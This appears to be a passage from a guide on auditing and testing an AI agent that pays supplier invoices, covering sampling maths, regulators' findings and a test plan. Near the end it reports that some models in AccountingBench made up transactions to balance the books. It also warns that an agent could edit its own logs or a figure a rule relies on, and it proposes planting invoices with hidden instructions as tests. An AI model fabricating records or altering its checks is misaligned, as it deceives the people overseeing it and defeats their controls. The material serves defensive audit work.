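In the posting example, if the company changes the threshold and then samples 299 entries at four minutes each, the review takes about 20 hours. In that time, an agent that posts 20 entries a minute could add nearly 24,000. The company should therefore test the new threshold on old entries first, or hold new postings until the review is complete.

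In another COSO case with the same difficulty, quarterly monitoring found that a vendor's update had made a contract-reading tool less accurate, and the team reversed the update within 24 hours. Quarterly monitoring may be frequent enough for contracts that lawyers later review, but an agent that pays 600 invoices a day would make about 39,000 payments in a quarter.

Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* argues that the guidance works best as an extension of COSO's framework rather than as a rulebook. That is fair, since a pump company and a bank need different limits. Deloitte also suggests monitoring the volume and size of transactions and how often people override the system, which at least gives a company something to measure. But companies using the guidance still have to work out the largest acceptable loss, the stopping time and the sample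 size for themselves.

COSO suggests checking outputs by comparing them across independent models, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What US audit bodies have said in 2026

Auditors, lawmakers, financial regulators and investors have pressed the PCAOB to act, sending it dozens of letters about its priorities, with AI near the top, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1* reports that the board had asked how to update its standards for AI in financial reporting, and describes plans for a process to answer new questions about auditing AI. Hagy's *PCAOB sets up firm consultation process* (2026) reports that the board established a consultation process for audit firms in June.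 Auditors still have to fit AI agents into standards written for people and fixed programs.

*AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a practice aid that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issued in October. The aid advises auditors to find out early how much a company relies on AI, including indirectly through other parts of the business. It also discusses how AI differs from ordinary automation when auditors assess risk.

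The AI may be hard to find. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2026), which represents public company auditors, warned of "invisible AI" inside everyday accounting software. A matching feature that an auditor tested last year as a fixed program might contain a language model this year. The company should ask its software vendors about this before anyone relies on last year's test.

### How many payments to check

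If a share p of payments is wrong and somebody checks n of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance, n has to be at least:

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

With 1% of payments wrong, this gives 299. A good shortcut for low error rates is to divide three by the error rate.

| Share of payments wrong | Payments to check | Time at four minutes each | Errors a day in 9,600 payments |
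|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 4 hours | 480 |
| 1% | 299 | 20 hours | 96 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 40 hours | 48 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 200 hours | about 10 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,000 hours | about 1 |

At the error rate in the last row, a reviewer would need a year of full-time work to have a good chance of finding one error, even though that rate produces about one bad payment every day.

A sample of 299 with no errors is still consistent with an error rate just under 1%, or about 95 bad payments a day. At $4,000 each, that would be $380,000 a day sent wrongly.

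The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If reviewers miss 30% of them, as people often did in the search experiments, the sample has to grow from 299 to 427. The formula also assumes that errors are scattered at random, but software faults tend to come in bursts. If the agent gets every payment wrong for one afternoon in a year of 250 working days, a random sample of 299 payments from the whole year has a 55% chance of including none from that afternoon. A small sample every day is better for catching such faults early.

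A sample of legitimate invoices is poor evidence of how the agent would handle a fraudulent one, so testers have to create fraudulent invoices.

### When to check everything

A rule can check all 9,600 payments in less time than a person needs to check one. So whenever the company can verify a payment by comparing it with a record, such as the delivery record or the supplier list, it should check every payment. This removes the risk that a sample misses an error, though a rule can find only the errors it was written to detect.

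That leaves questions such as whether "sealing kit" means the product on the order, or whether a repair belongs under maintenance or equipment. People can check a sample of those. The table then applies to fewer, less dangerous mistakes, because the rules have already dealt with payments to the wrong account and amounts that don't match.

The rules also need testing, with cases just inside and just outside each limit. If the agent can edit a figure that a rule relies on, the rule may pass every payment, whether or not it is within the limit.

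### What supervisors found at trading firms

Trading firms have been living with fast software for longer than payables departments, and supervisors have examined how well they test it. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten UK firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market. The weaknesses were mostly in testing, records and responsibility:

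- Some firms' simulations lacked sophistication or covered too few market conditions.
- Some had no clear definition of a material change, the kind that requires new tests.
- In some cases, nobody had recorded who owned the pre-trade controls, and compliance staff didn't understand how they worked.
- Firms that used another company's algorithm relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and some had a poor understanding of how the vendor had developed it.

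The last of these is probably the closest to the position of a company that rents an AI agent.

The better firms sent small pilot trades into the live market and examined each one closely. Many fully reviewed an existing algorithm before using it in a new market. Some looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as too minor to test.

The FCA based *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings. It didn't report sending bad orders through the firms' systems, so its favourable verdict on pre-trade checks is weaker evidence than a test would be. It also didn't say how many firms had each weakness. It required two firms to provide attestations, or formal assurances.

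The EU's review began in 2024, two years after the flash crash in Nordic share prices. Most firms had built in pre-trade controls, but their ways of setting up and managing them often differed and were "not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). Both reviews broadly found that firms usually have the controls but are less good at showing that they work.

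Under ESMA's 2026 guidance, which followed from that review, firms should test a pre-trade control before using it, after a major change to the algorithm that runs it, and after any event that suggests it isn't working or a market change that might defeat it. They should also watch for small adjustments that add up to an untested material change, a risk ESMA raises specifically for AI.

### A test plan for an agent that pays

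The company should write down what counts as failure before each test. If staff choose the pass mark after seeing the result, they will be tempted to choose one the agent has met. The tester should be someone who neither runs the agent nor set its limits.

| Test | When | Result that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Before launch, every quarter and after a change to the rules | One payment breaks a hard limit or reaches an unapproved account, or the checks miss more ambiguous errors than agreed |
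| Whole chain | Before launch and after a change to any connected system | Any route avoids a limit, or the total goes over the cap by even one payment |
| Replay | Before a new model, prompt or threshold goes live, and every month | Errors exceed the agreed number, or the agent makes a new kind of serious error that no other control stops |
| Rebuilding a payment | Every month, on payments chosen at random | Any step is missing, or the agent could have altered the record |

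COSO expects that companies may move from a single pass mark to a range of acceptable results for AI. That makes sense for ambiguous invoices, where no agent will always be right. It would be a mistake for a hard limit like the $2,500 block, because if even one payment in a thousand gets past it, a thief could work out which ones do and submit more like them.

### Planting errors and testing the whole chain

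Companies can plant errors to test the agent and the software around it, just as they can to keep human checkers alert. The tester mixes ordinary invoices with duplicates, invoices that contain inflated prices or hidden instructions, and invoices for deliveries that arrived short. The ordinary invoices are essential because a system that blocked everything would catch every planted error.

The sampling formula also gives the number of errors to plant. To be 95% confident that the checks catch at least 90% of ambiguous errors, the company can plant 29 and require the checks to catch all of them. To allow one miss, it needs to plant 46. It has to choose between these tests beforehand, because a team that reruns the 29-error test until it gets a clean result will eventually pass a poor system by luck.

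These figures apply only to errors like the planted ones. An attacker can study the system and try something else, so the tester should change the attacks each time. The PCAOB similarly wants auditors to make their tests less predictable by varying them from year to year.

For the whole-chain test, the company sends invoices through a copy of all its connected systems and follows them from the incoming e-mail to the ledger. The tester should try every way of paying, including cards and uploaded bank files, because a limit on one route can miss payments that take another, as happened with orders at Citigroup. The tester should also submit several payments at the same moment when only one fits under the cap.

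The test should also put more payments through the system than it handles in real use. EU rules require trading systems to cope with twice their highest volume of the previous six months, according to ESMA. The pump company's agent makes 66 payments on its busiest day, so the test should use at least 132. If the duplicate check falls behind and lets payments through before examining them, the system fails the test, even if the check later flags every duplicate.

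A test copy can differ from the live system, so the last stage is a few small real payments between the company's own accounts, with someone watching each one. Drills in stopping the actor can use the same test system.

### Replaying old invoices after a change

Before a new model goes live, the company runs it on old invoices and compares its decisions with the correct ones. A thousand invoices may be too few to detect a doubled error rate. If the old model got 0.5% wrong and the new one gets 1% wrong, the new one should make about ten errors in 1,000 invoices, but it would make nine or fewer 46% of the time. With 4,000 invoices and a limit of 28 errors, a model with a true error rate of 1% would pass only about 3% of the time. A model as accurate as the old one would fail about 3% of the time.

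An agent that pays 600 invoices a day handles 4,000 within seven working days, and can reprocess them in under three and a half hours. Reading only the cases where the new decision differs from what the company finally paid saves time, but it misses any old error that nobody noticed and the new model repeats. Reviewers should therefore also check some of the cases where the two agree.

The total number of errors can stay the same while the errors become more dangerous. Suppose the old and new versions each make 20 errors, but the old one misfiles repairs and the new one pays in full for short deliveries. The new version loses more money, so it should fail the test unless another control reliably stops those payments.

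Because the agent's output varies, the hardest invoices need more than one test run each. If the agent misreads a particular invoice one time in five, a single run has a 20% chance of revealing the error, and ten runs have an 89% chance.

Ten edits to the prompt could each add 0.1 percentage points to the agent's error rate without anybody noticing, and together raise it from 0.5% to 1.5%. The monthly replay should therefore compare the agent with the version the company originally approved, as well as with last month's.

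If the vendor allows it, the company should pin the model version and update it only after a replay. Otherwise, it can run the same 50 invoices through the model every morning before the agent starts. If one or two answers usually differ from the day before and today eight do, the agent should stay off until someone finds out why.

### Rebuilding one payment

The last test starts with a payment chosen at random from the bank statement. A person who wasn't involved has to rebuild its history from the records. For the seal invoice, with 250 seals delivered out of 400, those records should show:

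1. The order for 400 seals at $46 each, and who approved it.
2. The supplier's invoice exactly as it arrived, and the warehouse's record of 250 seals.
3. The agent's instructions, model version and settings at the time, everything it read, and its proposed payment of $18,400.
4. The rule's result of $11,500, and the hold it placed on the payment.
5. The amount the checker entered, and the approval for $11,500.
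6. The bank's reference and the time of payment.
7. The ledger entry.

The system has to save the agent's output at step 3 because running the agent again on the same invoice and instructions might produce a different answer. The system should also save the agent's explanation, but only as a record of what the agent wrote, not as proof of why it chose $18,400.

The tester should also trace instructions forward to the ledger, because starting from the bank statement can't reveal an invoice that the agent never paid. A program can check every payment for missing links, leaving people to judge whether the documents make sense.

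Even a complete log is not reliable evidence if the agent could have edited it. Some models in AccountingBench made up transactions to balance the books, and an agent that can edit its own log could falsify that too. The PCAOB wants auditors who test a company's controls over electronic information to also test the general controls over its computer systems, where applicable. For these logs, that means checking who can change or delete an entry. The company should also keep the logs for years, because some frauds in the ACFE survey ran for more than five years before anyone found them.
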